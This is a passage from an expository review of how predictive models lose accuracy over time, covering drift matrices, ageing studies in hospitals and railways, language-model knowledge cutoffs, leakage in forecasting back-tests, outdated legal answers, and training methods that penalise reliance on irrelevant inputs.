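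The theory assumes that the same model produces the same data regardless of when someone deploys it. It therefore covers the app's effect on its listeners, but not a new fashion in music or a redesign of a search engine. A company's recent data mixes all of these effects, so the company often cannot tell how much of the change its own model caused.

### Trading signals after publication

Financial markets provide some of the best measurements of how people respond to a known pattern. If a study shows that one kind of share tends to do better than others, investors can buy it until its price rises and the advantage shrinks. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) collected 97 such patterns from 80 academic studies. For each, they calculated the return from buying the fifth of shares with the highest predicted returns and betting against the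 fifth with the lowest.

The average return was 0.582% a month over the period each original study covered. It fell to 0.402% between the end of that period and publication, and to 0.264% after publication. A regression that compares each signal with its own returns in the original period estimates declines of 26% before publication and 58% after it.

McLean and Pontiff can separate the effect of luck from the effect of publication because of the gap before publication, which averaged 56 months. Researchers who try many signals will find some that worked only by luck, much as Google's engineers found basketball. A lucky signal should stop working on new data, even before anyone has read about it. Luck can therefore explain at most the first 26% of the fall, and probably less, since some investors may have seen early drafts. The further fall of 32 percentage points came after publication and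 is a minimum estimate of publication's effect.

Other evidence suggests that investors were trading on the studies. After publication, investors traded the shares concerned more and bet more against those that a signal ranked worst. Returns fell less for signals that relied on shares that are expensive or risky to trade. The decline remained after McLean and Pontiff allowed for a general downward trend. On average, the signals still kept a little under half of their original return.

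According to Swedroe's *Published Results Impact Future Results*, a follow-up study by Calluzzo, Moneta and Topaloglu concluded that trading by institutions helps reduce the value of published signals and make prices more accurate. Swedroe also says hedge funds play an important part in this. A trading model that does well on old prices may therefore do worse once others know about it.

### Gaming

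Spammers and fraudsters, unlike investors who trade on a published signal, are trying to mislead. When a filter starts to block a phrase, spammers reword their messages, and the phrase stops being a useful sign of spam. The same happens to any public measure that people have a reason to manipulate. In an example from the *Science* article, political campaigns worked out how to make their candidates trend on Twitter because they knew that journalists were watching.

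Suppose a lender learns that 90 of every 100 applicants with low card balances repay their loans. Fifty other applicants find this out and borrow from relatives to clear their cards for a month before they apply. Only 30 of them repay. Of the 150 applicants who now have low balances, 120 repay, so the repayment rate has dropped from 90% to 80%. If the 50 had instead paid off their cards from savings and kept them clear, some might have become safer borrowers, and the lender would have been right to count their low balances in their favour.

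*Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) surveys research on this kind of behaviour. Most of it starts from what each person wants and how hard it is for them to change their data, while performative prediction assumes only that the data change smoothly as the model changes. Perdomo and colleagues combined the two in a simulation using the records of 18,357 borrowers. Simulated applicants could alter three of the ten features, such as their number of open credit lines, to lower their predicted risk, but these changes did not affect whether they defaulted.

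When features were hard to change, retraining settled within a few rounds. When they were easy to change, applicants' data shifted so much in response to each new model that retraining never settled. Updating the model one small step at a time, instead of fully retraining it, also settled when features were hard to change. None of those runs met the condition that guarantees settling, so retraining may still work for a lender that doesn't meet it.

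## How accuracy changes as a model ages

A model's age is the time since it was last trained. If a lender stops retraining its model, the model stays the same while borrowers change. Researchers measure the effect of age by training a model on data up to some date, then testing it on later periods for which they already know the outcomes.

### The drift matrix

A single cutoff date might fall just before an unusual year, so researchers repeat the test with many cutoffs and put the scores in a table called a drift matrix. The rows are training cutoffs and the columns are test periods. This invented example gives the AUC of a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital:

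| Training data up to | Test on 2021 | Test on 2022 | Test on 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| 2022 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| 2023 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.85 |

The diagonal, from top left to bottom right, has the scores on held-out patients from the last year of the training data. The cells to its right have the scores for later years. *Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) defines decay as the average of the diagonal minus the average of all the cells to its right, which here is 0.877 − 0.830 = 0.047.

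Along the top row, the 2021 model's AUC falls by 0.10 in two years, but age accounts for only half of that. Even a model with training data up to 2023 scores only 0.85 on the patients of 2023, so they were harder to predict. The cost of age is the remaining gap of 0.05 between the old model and the fresh one in the same year. Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer*, divide this gap by the fresh model's lead over guessing:

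A(Δ) = average over t of (AUCₜ − AUCₜ₋Δ) / (AUCₜ − 0.5).

Both scores are for test year t. AUCₜ is the score of a model trained in that year, and AUCₜ₋Δ is the score of a model trained Δ years earlier. In the example, the 2021 model has lost 0.05/0.35, or 14%, of the lead after two years.

Comparing an old model with a newly trained one can reveal ageing that the old model's scores alone don't show. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* describes a model trained on emergency patients from 2016 and 2017. Its AUC rose from 0.860 on data from those years to an average of 0.875 over the next six, but a version retrained every half-year averaged 0.893 over the same six years.

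A model's score can also fall for reasons other than age. *A machine learning framework for predicting healthcare insurance claim denials* reports that a model's precision-recall score was 0.881 in the first month after training and 0.777 over the first twelve months. That score depends on how common the outcome is, and denials had fallen from 45% of claims to 33%. The model's AUC, which does not depend on how common the outcome is, fell by only 0.035.

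### 20,000 simulated deployments

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) ran an early, broad study of how models age, *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*. They used 32 datasets: flight delays at 15 US airports, the next day's closing price of 11 shares, waiting times at four outpatient clinics, and the next day's temperature and humidity in Basel. On each dataset they trained a linear model, a random forest, gradient-boosted trees and a neural network.

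For each of the 128 pairings they simulated 20,000 deployments. Each time, the program picked a random date, trained the model on the year before it, picked a random age dT and measured the model's error at that age. The result was the relative error,

E_rel(dT) = MSE(t₀ + dT) / MSE(t₀),

where MSE is the mean squared error and t₀ is the date of deployment. A value of 1 means that the model is as accurate as when it was new. Vela and colleagues kept only pairings in which the new model explained 70% to 90% of the variation in the outcome. If a model explained 80% and its relative error then rose to 2, it would explain only 60%, provided the outcome still varied as much as before.

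Accuracy degraded in 91% of the pairings of model and dataset. In some, the error grew gradually, at a linear rate or slower, and occasionally shrank again. In others, a model worked well for a long time and then failed suddenly. One neural network was accurate for a year before its error rose sharply, while a linear model with the same data stayed accurate for several years. In a third group, the typical error stayed moderate but the gap between the better and worse deployments widened, so someone who watched only the average could miss a growing risk of very bad predictions.

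Errors in predicting clinic waits and flight delays rose and fell in a 365-day cycle, although the original data had no visible seasonal pattern. A neural network trained on three months of weather data had higher error peaks than one trained on a full year.

The 91% is hard to interpret because Vela and colleagues do not state how much worse a model had to get to be counted in it. Elsewhere in the paper they treat a model as accurate while its relative error is below 2, but they do not apply this limit to the 91%. The figure therefore indicates how common worsening was, but not how large it typically was.

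The choice of datasets further limits the result. Airports and shares accounted for 26 of the 32 datasets, and therefore 104 of the 128 pairings. Airports share storms and holidays, and shares tend to rise and fall together, so these were far from 104 independent tests. Only 11 or 12 pairings did not degrade. If all of them were among the 24 clinic and weather pairings, about half of the pairings in those two fields did not degrade.

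Some of the failures may also reflect how particular models work. A random forest averages outcomes from its training data, so it cannot predict a share price above the highest in its training year, and its error has to grow if the share keeps rising. That limit has little bearing on a hospital's risk model. The review *High Time for Pathology AI* treats degradation as possible rather than certain, and warns against reading the 91% as the share of pathology tools that will degrade.

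A fixed model's expected error cannot change while the joint distribution of inputs and answers stays the same, so any lasting decline in accuracy must involve some shift in that distribution. Vela and colleagues argue that ageing is separate from data drift, because they trained models at random dates and because two models can age differently on the same data. But under a steady drift, the data will change after any training date. They also excluded datasets with abrupt changes in the outcome, which does not rule out slow changes or changes in how the inputs relate to the outcome. Their evidence does support the narrower claim that the same shift can ruin one model and barely affect another.

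### How large the losses are

Outside these simulations, accuracy declines less uniformly. *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025) tracked forecasts of processor and memory use on 16 data series from computers. The error stayed roughly constant in most cases but grew gradually on some machines.

Hospital models tend to lose accuracy slowly. In *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay*, Zhao, Shu and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model on each year of Hong Kong intensive-care records from 2008 to 2017 and tested all ten on patients from 2018. The AUC for predicting death was 0.852 for the 2008 model and 0.878 for the 2017 model, though the 2013 model scored highest, at 0.881. Measured from chance (an AUC of 0.5), the 2008 model's score was about 7% lower than the 2017 model's. Language models also do better on nearby years than on distant ones,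 according to *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026).

Xiong and colleagues found larger losses in models that predict suicide attempts from the records of mental-health patients at Mass General Brigham, a US hospital group. After eight years, a model trained on a single year had lost more than 17% of its lead, and one trained on all the years up to its cutoff had lost 12%. A method that aims for the best worst-case result lost only 5%, but its AUC when new was as low as 0.72 in its worst year, compared with 0.83 for the method Xiong and colleagues propose, which lost 8%. A weak model has little lead to lose, so its low rate of decay is not a good reason to choose it.

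These studies all test models on old records, but *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four systems that doctors used, unchanged, for 18 to 24 months. After the first six months, their AUCs were 0.02 to 0.07 lower than in the tests before release, a loss of 6% to 19% of their margin above 0.5, the AUC of random guessing.

The models' calibration declined sooner than their AUC. For the system that warned of patients getting worse, the AUC fell only from 0.82 to 0.81 in the first six months, but the calibration slope fell from 1.01 to 0.88, and later to 0.71. At a slope of 1, differences between patients in predicted log-odds match the real ones, but at 0.71 the real differences are only 71% as large, so the system exaggerates how far apart patients' risks are. The model's age may not explain all of this decline, because live data can differ from test data from the first day,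 and doctors who act on a warning can change the outcome it predicted.

### Portraits, reviews and research papers

*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first broad collection of datasets for testing models on later years, with six tasks that include recognising land use in satellite images and predicting deaths in hospital. The researchers reported an average drop of 20% on later data, though the drops calculated from their scores for one fixed cutoff average closer to 15%. Those drops ranged from 4 points for satellite images to about 18 for hospital deaths and yearbook portraits. They included only datasets on which accuracy dropped substantially, so the average describes hard cases. None of the 12 alternative training methods they tested consistently did better than ordinary training.

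Holzinger and Colletti studied two of the same topics using full drift matrices. Their first dataset has 37,921 portraits from US high-school yearbooks between 1905 and 2013, and the task is to recognise each student's sex. Hairstyles, clothes and picture quality changed greatly over that period.

They compared several network designs. A plain network treats the picture as one long list of pixels, while a convolutional network builds its features from small patches and can recognise a pattern anywhere in the picture. They also used nine large image networks that others had trained on general image collections, keeping these frozen and training only a final layer on the portraits. The table gives averages over all training cutoffs, and its last column gives the share of its lead over guessing (50% accuracy) that each model lost.

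| Model | Accuracy at the training cutoff | Accuracy on later years | Points lost | Share of lead lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional network | 92.7% | 79.0% | 13.7 | 32% |
| Large plain network | 84.9% | 72.7% | 12.2 | 35% |
| Most accurate frozen network | 79.8% | 70.6% | 9.2 | 31% |
| Steadiest frozen network | 65.8% | 57.9% | 7.9 | 50% |
| Smallest plain network | 69.4% | 62.3% | 7.1 | 37% |

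Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the features that best separate the sexes within one period are also the first to lose their meaning. As evidence, they mapped which pixels influenced the models' answers. The influential pixels were concentrated in two small spots at the eyes for a convolutional network trained on data up to 1970, but spread over the whole frame for a plain network.

The most accurate networks lost the most points, which supports this view, but the last column is evidence against it. The convolutional networks lost no larger a share of their lead than the others, and the steadiest frozen network lost half of its small lead. The convolutional networks also remained the most accurate on later years, except at the longest gaps, where every model was close to guessing. On these figures, a developer would do best to choose the network with the highest starting score.

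The model that leads on fixed benchmarks is not always the right choice. *LiveHouse-TS* (2026) tests forecasting models on new data as it arrives. Two models that led the fixed benchmarks, Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5, ranked near the bottom for stability. A later section covers how often rankings on old data carry over to new data.

The yearbook results also differ between cutoffs, which the averages don't show. With portraits up to 1944, the frozen networks lost 21 points and the convolutional networks lost 17. With portraits up to 1978, every family of models became more accurate on later years, the convolutional networks by about 5 points. The models cannot have improved with age, so the later portraits must have been easier than those from 1978. Decay as Holzinger and Colletti define it compares scores from different years, so it cannot separate the effect of a model's age from changes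 in how difficult the portraits are.

The second dataset has 300,000 Amazon reviews from 2014 to 2023, and the models predict each review's star rating. Recurrent networks, which read a review word by word, had the lowest errors at the start, but their accuracy fell the most over time. Their average error on later reviews was still at least as low as that of simple networks that ignore word order. Among models trained only on the first half of 2014, however, the recurrent networks did worse on later reviews, with a mean squared error of 1.10 compared with 0.99 for the simple networks. The cause could be that six months of reviews was too little training data, rather than that the features were unstable.

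The third task was to sort research papers on the online archive arXiv into seven subjects, using papers from 2000 to 2025. Every design the researchers trained started with an AUC of 97% to 98% and lost about 3 points, so there was no trade-off between accuracy and decay. Holzinger and Colletti explain that every model received its text through a pretrained language model, RoBERTa, which already represented a paper's topic well. But RoBERTa dates from 2019, so a model with a 2008 cutoff had help from text written years later, which may make the decay look smaller than it would have been for a model built in 2008.

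The difference between the two designs was much smaller in larger networks. Among networks with about 95,000 adjustable numbers, the plain one lost 7.1 points on the portraits and the convolutional one 12.3. Among those with about 2.1 million, the losses were 12.2 and 13.7. The frozen networks differed from the rest in size, training data and how much of the network the researchers trained, so the study cannot show why they lost fewer points. Holzinger and Colletti acknowledge that design and size are partly confounded, and they did not test which individual features stayed stable.

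### Train delays in the Netherlands

Bao, Alsahag and Mohammadi Ziabari (2026) compared groups of features in *Predicting Delayed Train Trajectories on the Dutch Railway Network*, using passenger services from 2019 to 2024 divided into 72 months. They trained each model on one month and tested it on that month and on later ones. For each connection between neighbouring stations, the model predicted whether more than about 26% of a month's trains would be late or cancelled. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on delayed connections and the accuracy on punctual ones, so guessing scores 0.5.

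| Features used | Same month | Later months |
|---|---|---|
| Network layout | 0.646 | 0.595 |
| Weather | 0.638 | 0.499 |
| All features | 0.702 | 0.563 |

The figures are for gradient-boosted trees. Weather was almost as useful as layout within the same month and useless in later months. Adding it to the other features raised the score within the month and lowered it afterwards, as one would expect from an unstable feature. The weather at any moment is much the same across a country as small as the Netherlands, so a model with one month of data can learn only which slightly colder or wetter places happened to have delays. Weather can still cause delays, and a model trained on several years might use it well.

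Layout seems to have lost accuracy too, but Bao and colleagues found no significant decline when they compared the scores month by month. The apparent decline probably comes from pooling the months. The share of delayed connections varied between 10% and 90% from month to month. Suppose 90 of 100 connections are delayed in one month and 10 of 100 in the next. A model that predicts delays everywhere in the first month and nowhere in the second scores 0.9 when the months are pooled, but only 0.5 within each month, because it cannot tell one connection from another. Pooling raises the score of a model tested on its own month, because its predictions reflect how common delays were that month, but an older model doesn't get this boost. The ability to tell connections apart within a month held up over time.

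Even that result depends on how the data is split. The comparison above split each month's data by date. When the researchers held out a set of connections instead, the score for layout fell from 0.584 to 0.556, a significant decline.

Bao and colleagues also checked how often each input's distribution changed significantly from one month to the next. Weather inputs changed in 84.8% of cases, layout in 6.9%, and a measure of how busy each connection had recently been in 1.4%. Yet the score for that last measure fell from 0.676 to 0.580. A feature with a steady distribution can still be unstable, because its relation to the answer can change.

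Choosing among features does not help when every feature's relation to the labels changes. *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift* reports that models using measurements of gene activity did worse on later data than a constant guess would have, whichever version of the measurements they received. It attributes this to a change in how the measurements related to the labels.

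The most accurate forecast in the railway study used no trained model. Predicting that each connection would do the same as in the previous month scored 0.808, and repeating the result from the same month a year earlier scored 0.719. No trained model scored above 0.600 on later months. The simple forecasts had an advantage because their information was at most a year old, while the models could be several years old. Last month's delays can also show that a line has just become unreliable, which the layout of the tracks cannot, because it hardly changes.

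## Language models and events after their training data

Language models learn to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Like the older models of Dutch train delays, they lack the latest information, because their developers stop collecting text on a certain date, the *knowledge cutoff*, and then train and test each model for months before releasing it. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) lists the cutoffs of several current models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, has a stated cutoff of 16 February 2026 and came out on 9 July, so it was almost five months out of date on its first day in use. Much of its training text was probably far older, because the web collections that developers train on go back a decade or more.

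### One model for each year of web text

In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum measured how much web text changes over time and how much the change harms a model's performance. They used three large collections of web text, the longest of which covers 2013 to 2025. In all three, documents grew longer and easier to compress, and the mix of topics moved further from that of 2013 almost every year. Part of this came from how the text was collected. In 2017 Common Crawl, the web archive behind the collections, began to cover many more sites, and the number of distinct sites doubled in one collection and tripled in the other two.

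The researchers then trained a separate model on each year of each collection. Every model had 411 million adjustable numbers and saw about 8.2 billion tokens. They tested each one on text from the other years and recorded its loss, L(s, t), where s is the training year and t the test year. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. As in a comparison of old and fresh models in a drift matrix, they then subtracted the loss of a model trained on the test year itself:

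ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t).

This *excess loss* is the increase in loss caused by the mismatch between the years. Suppose a model trained on text from 2015 has a loss of 3.30 on text from 2020, and a model trained on text from 2020 has a loss of 3.20. The excess loss is 0.10, so the older model typically gives the right token about 90% (e^−0.10) of the probability that the newer one does.

Excess loss was lowest for neighbouring years and grew smoothly with the gap in all three collections. It was also larger when models trained on earlier text had to predict later text than in the reverse case. A likely reason is that pages from 2020 still discuss the events of 2015, but not vice versa. Users always face the harder case, because nobody can train a model on text from the future. But these were small models, each trained on one year of text, so the size of their losses is weak evidence of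 how a commercial model trained on many years at once would perform.

Training on more old text does not always help a model predict new text. Thomas and colleagues also compared models trained on all the web text up to a given date with models trained on only the last five years of it. The five-year models were usually better at predicting the next year's web pages and medical abstracts, but there was no clear difference for arXiv research papers.

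### Old scores as forecasts of new ones

Developers usually report a benchmark result as one average over questions from many years. People who choose a model by that average are using it to forecast how the model will do on new questions. Thomas and colleagues tested how accurate that forecast is. They ran 19 versions of open models on 12 benchmarks with dated questions, covering tasks such as classifying patents, matching legal citations and rating the severity of software flaws. They then predicted each period's score from earlier scores and measured the average error, given here in points on a 100-point scale.

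| Forecast of the next score | Error for the next year | Error for the next month |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all earlier scores | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Latest score | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Chronos-2, a forecasting model | 1.9 | 1.3 |

Using the latest yearly score instead of the historical average cut the error by about a third. It could also change which model looked best. On a benchmark of research papers, Llama 3.1 70B had the best historical average in all 11 test years, but Qwen3 32B in its reasoning mode did best in 10 of them. The latest monthly score also had a smaller error than the historical average, but it was worse for choosing the best model, because most of its advantage came from avoiding errors that all 19 versions shared, which do not change the ranking.

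Language models do not always score lower on newer questions. GPT-5.6 Sol and its sister model Luna were less accurate on newer questions about which papers a scientific passage cites, but more accurate on newer questions about news articles. The knowledge cutoff probably explains neither trend, since the citation questions end in 2025 and the news questions in 2020, both before Sol's cutoff. The questions may have become harder or easier, or the training text may have covered some years better than others.

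Most of the 12 benchmarks likewise cover years included in the models' training data, so the table mainly measures how scores vary with the date of the question. The best evidence about later questions comes from LiveCodeBench, a collection of dated programming problems. On problems published after each model's cutoff, predicting from the latest month's score still gave 39% less error than predicting from the historical average.

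### Remembering the outcome

In the studies of ageing described earlier, researchers chose training data that ended before the test period. Users of a commercial language model cannot choose its training data. If they ask it in late 2026 to forecast an event of 2024, its training text may already describe the outcome. The model can then be right without any skill at forecasting, so a good result on a test of past events, called a *back-test*, may not show that it can predict events that have not happened yet.

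*HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) tested this by changing dates. Jia gave 15 models monthly snapshots of real US economic figures with the true date, no date, or a date that was wrong by five and a half years, and asked them to propose trades that bet on rising or falling prices. Jia then compared how often the proposals bet on a fall in crisis months, such as late 2008, and in calm years. For many models, the date alone made proposals for crisis months more pessimistic, and when the date was wrong, the pessimism followed the date instead of the figures. Both effects appeared in all six models from 2026 and in four of five from 2025, but in none of the three 2024 models that Jia could measure. The date is an unstable feature here because it correlates with the right answer for 2008 but carries no information about next month.

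Jia also cites an audit of five trading systems built on language models. Their Sharpe ratios (return relative to how much it fluctuates) fell by 51–62% when the test period was after the models' training cutoff. Some of that fall may have other causes, since published trading signals also lose much of their return on new data.

Even a partial memory of an outcome can make a model's forecast look much more accurate. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, calculate this effect for the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Suppose an event happened, and a model with no memory of it would have given it a probability of 40%. The score would be (1 − 0.4)² = 0.36. If a trace of the outcome in the training text pulls the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the score falls to 0.09, which removes three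 quarters of the squared error. In general, moving the forecast a fraction w of the way to the outcome removes a share w(2 − w) of the squared error.

To check this, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of a Qwen model further on 95 million tokens each, including invented news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions. One copy's documents stated how each event had turned out, and the other's did not. A single document with the outcome improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 documents improved it by 0.063. The benefit was 13 times larger for the hardest fifth of the questions than for the easiest fifth. The formula overestimated the benefit on the hardest questions, so it is only a rough guide there.

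### Finding where the knowledge ends

A model's stated training cutoff can be earlier or later than the real one, which complicates the obvious remedy of testing the model only on events after its cutoff. To estimate the real date, Li and colleagues wrote 200 multiple-choice questions about the financial news of each month from January 2023 to September 2026, then looked for the month when each model's accuracy finished falling from its earlier, higher level. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, used 2,226 dated facts about US share prices, interest rates and economic statistics, and looked for the last quarter in which accuracy was still well above chance.

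| Model | Stated cutoff | Measured end of knowledge | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | April 2026 | June 2026 | Li and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | February 2026 | June 2026 | Li and colleagues |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | March 2026 | Li and colleagues |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 | Li and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | September 2024 | Third quarter of 2024 | Qian and colleagues |
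| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | Second quarter of 2021 | Qian and colleagues |

Jia's measure, the last month whose outcome a model can still reproduce, fell up to eight months before the developer's stated cutoff date. The risky error is a stated date that is too early, as with GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone who tested that model on events from March 2026 onwards would have counted some outcomes from its training data as forecasts.

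Li and colleagues asked Sol for the past earnings per share of 50 large companies. It was right for 87% of the results published before its knowledge began to fade and 31% of those published after it had faded. They then gave it each company's earlier accounts and asked for a forecast. The error more than doubled in the later period, but it rose by about as much for an older model used as a control. Later earnings were harder to predict in general, so the loss of memory explains little of the increase. In a separate task, Sol and three other models did get worse relative to the control at ranking US shares and funds by their future returns, but there was no significant change for Chinese ones.

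Asking a model what it knows does not solve the problem, because its answer can be wrong in either direction. Qian and colleagues had models pick the right value for each fact from a short list and, in a separate question, choose between saying they knew the value and saying they were guessing. On facts that a simple rule could not guess, GPT-5 was right 76% of the time, compared with 27% for chance, but it claimed to know only 38% of the full set. Among the facts it denied knowing, it was right 61% of the time. For example, it denied knowing Intel's closing price for January 2021 but picked the correct value, 55.51 dollars. Llama 3.3 70B kept claiming to know facts for seven quarters after its measured knowledge ended.

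Telling a language model to answer as if it were an earlier date mostly changes whether it claims to know an outcome, and has little effect on its accuracy. With that instruction, GPT-5's claims to know an outcome fell from 39% of facts to 1%, while its accuracy fell from 76% to 75%. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) reached a similar conclusion with nine models and 477 forecasting questions, and recommends against testing models on events from before their training cutoff at all.

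Better instructions help a little. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) told Llama 3.3 70B to ignore everything later than a date on or before a historical event, then asked whether the event had ever occurred. The correct answer was therefore no. A plain instruction worked 72% of the time. Requiring the model to first restate its cutoff and recall relevant facts with their dates raised this to 90%. This method still failed one time in ten even though the question named the event, and it worked only 59% of the time on questions about the consequences of later events.

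### Search results that contain the answer

A search tool can reveal the outcome to a forecasting model even if the model's training text does not. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) gives the example of asking a model, as if it were July 2024, whether Alphabet's share price would reach $190 by December. A seemingly harmless query such as "Google stock price analysis" may return an article reporting that it did.

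*OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that tries to prevent models from learning outcomes through either training or search. It admits a question only if the forecast date falls after the model's stated training cutoff. The search tool returns only pages dated before the day the outcome became known, and a second model filters out results that still contain later information. An audit found leaks in 1.37% of the remaining results. Leaks through search are therefore easier to control than leaks through training. The control on training still depends on the cutoff the developer states, so the test would admit questions from the spring of 2026 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

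Tests on events that have not happened yet avoid all of these problems. But researchers have to wait for the outcomes, and they cannot repeat the test later under the same conditions, because by then the web will have changed and newer models may have been trained on the answers.

### Does accuracy really fall after the cutoff?

Researchers often take a drop in accuracy after a model's training cutoff as a sign that the model had seen the earlier questions or their answers. *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026) reports such a drop for Gemini 3 Pro in repairing crashes in an operating system's kernel. On two measures of success, the model scored 6.85% and 22.73% higher on bugs from before its January 2025 cutoff than on later ones. The later bugs needed fixes of similar size and came mostly from the same parts of the kernel, so they were probably not much harder.

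In *Test of Time* (2025), Zhang, Dev and colleagues found that the drop in accuracy after a model's training cutoff can depend on how the benchmark is built. They had a language model write 1,643 multi-step questions from mathematics and physics papers published over 26 months, then tested eight models on them. Average accuracy was 2.2 percentage points higher on questions from papers after the cutoff. When they instead blanked out key terms in abstracts from the same set of papers and asked three models to fill them in, all three did worse on the later papers, by 0.7 to 2.3 points.

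They also had a model rewrite the LiveCodeBench problems without changing the solutions, and the clear drop on that benchmark disappeared. On quiz questions about news events, rewriting reduced GPT-4o mini's drop only from 7.6 points to 5.0.

Their explanation is that a model recalls a source when a question copies its wording, but not when the question is rewritten. They tested this on OLMo 2, a model with public training data, using 40 papers known to be in that data. A method that estimates which training documents most influenced an answer ranked the source paper first for 77.5% of the fill-in questions but only 17.5% of the rewritten ones. The sample is small, but the result fits the others. As the researchers point out, steady accuracy across the cutoff therefore does not prove that a benchmark is free of leaked material.

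Zhang and Stadie show that a fall in a model's forecasting scores over time does not prove that it had memorised the earlier answers. They tested five leading models using only questions whose outcomes became known after each model's cutoff, so none of the models could have memorised an answer. Four of the five still did better on the earlier half of the questions than on the later half. Knowledge of recent events helps a model forecast what happens next, and that knowledge goes out of date. In a simple comparison of scores, this ordinary ageing looks the same as the loss of memorised answers. Zhang and Stadie prove that back-test scores alone cannot separate the two, however many questions there are.

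Staleness and memorisation can be distinguished with outside information. If staleness builds up gradually but memorised answers stop at the cutoff, a sudden jump at exactly that date points to memory. LiveCodeBench scores for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a jump of about nine percentage points at each model's cutoff. On forecasting questions, Zhang and Stadie found a jump at GPT-5.5's December 2025 cutoff when they compared the model with archived live forecasts by related models, but not when they compared it with models from other companies. They found no significant jump for three other leading models, but their test could have missed small ones.

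The drop after the cutoff is therefore sometimes a real loss of accuracy and sometimes a correction to a score that was too high. Either way, the score on later questions is the better guide for choosing a model, as long as those questions resemble the ones the model will get.

### Laws that have changed

A model can also give an answer that used to be correct. When a legislature amends a statute, the right answer to the same question changes, which is concept shift. Prior, Schultz and Grabmair built 312 questions about German law to test this in *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026). A language model drafted the questions from dated versions of six statutes, and legal experts rejected more than half of the drafts. In one question, a tenant objects to an eviction notice by email in February 2025. Until the end of 2024 the objection had to be in writing and signed, but since January 2025 an email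 has been enough.

The researchers tested two models with training cutoffs before the amendments on 115 questions like this. The table gives the share of answers with a fully correct outcome.

| Model | No sources | Web search | Statutes filtered by date |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1 | 40% | 47% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24% | 63% | 83–87% |

Many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer, so guessing would get about half of those right. Without sources the models did worse than that, because the researchers had chosen questions for which the old law gives the wrong answer. Claude declined to answer 22 of the 115 questions, while ChatGPT-5.1 declined none, so its users would have had no warning that an answer might be wrong. Neither model gave any answer with fully correct reasoning.

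In the last column, a program read the date of the events in the question and searched only the versions of the law in force on that date. The model then answered from the text it received. Even so, only about half of the answers had fully correct reasoning. A language model graded the answers, and its scores agreed closely with a legal expert's on a sample of 192.

Date filtering matters because the law that applies to a case is not always the newest one. In another question, a police officer orders a blood test from a drunk driver in March 2017 without asking a judge, although one is available. That was unlawful at the time, but an amendment that August allowed it. On 113 questions of this kind, Claude Opus 4.5 was right 35% of the time without sources, 64% with web search and about 80% with statutes filtered by date. ChatGPT-5.2 was right 50% of the time without sources, 47% with web search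 and 73% with filtered statutes. DeepSeek V3.2 improved less, from 37% to between 44% and 50%.

Web search also scored 0.20 to 0.24 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, for events after October 2014 than for earlier ones, probably because search engines favour the current version of a law. When Prior and colleagues removed the date filter from their own system, its accuracy dropped substantially. A search tool corrects outdated knowledge only if it finds the version of the law that applied at the time of the event.

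Language models have the same problem with medical questions. Prior and colleagues describe a study in which Vladika and others tested eight models on questions whose accepted answers had changed with new evidence. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that needed the current answer, and the models often gave the old one because older literature dominates their training text. A later training cutoff would probably not be enough to fix this. If 100 older papers recommend a treatment and three recent reviews advise against it, a model trained on all 103 still has far more training text in favour of the treatment.

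## Training models to rely on chosen features

Looking up the current law corrects a model's information but does not change which features the model relies on. To change those, developers have to train the model differently, with information that ordinary training does not use, such as which inputs are irrelevant or which hospital each example came from. This information is often expensive to collect, and sometimes nobody has it.

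### Penalising sensitivity to irrelevant inputs

If people know which part of an input should not matter, they can penalise a model for reacting to it. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, did this with a mask A, where Aₙⱼ is 1 if input j of example n (one pixel, say) should not affect the answer, and 0 otherwise. Training then minimises

L = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ (Aₙⱼ · ∂/∂xₙⱼ Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ².

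The first term is the ordinary loss, in which yₙₖ is 1 if k is the right class for example n and ŷₙₖ is the probability the model gives that class. The derivative in the second term measures how much the model's log-probabilities change when input j changes slightly, so this term grows when the model is sensitive to a masked input. The third term is a standard penalty on large weights, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two penalties.

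To test the method, Ross and colleagues put a small grey square in a random corner of each picture of a handwritten digit. In training, the shade of the square indicated the digit, but in the test pictures it was random. A small network that scored 96% on the ordinary digits scored 99.6% on the altered training pictures and 55% on the altered test pictures. When they masked the squares and trained again, its test accuracy matched its score on ordinary digits.

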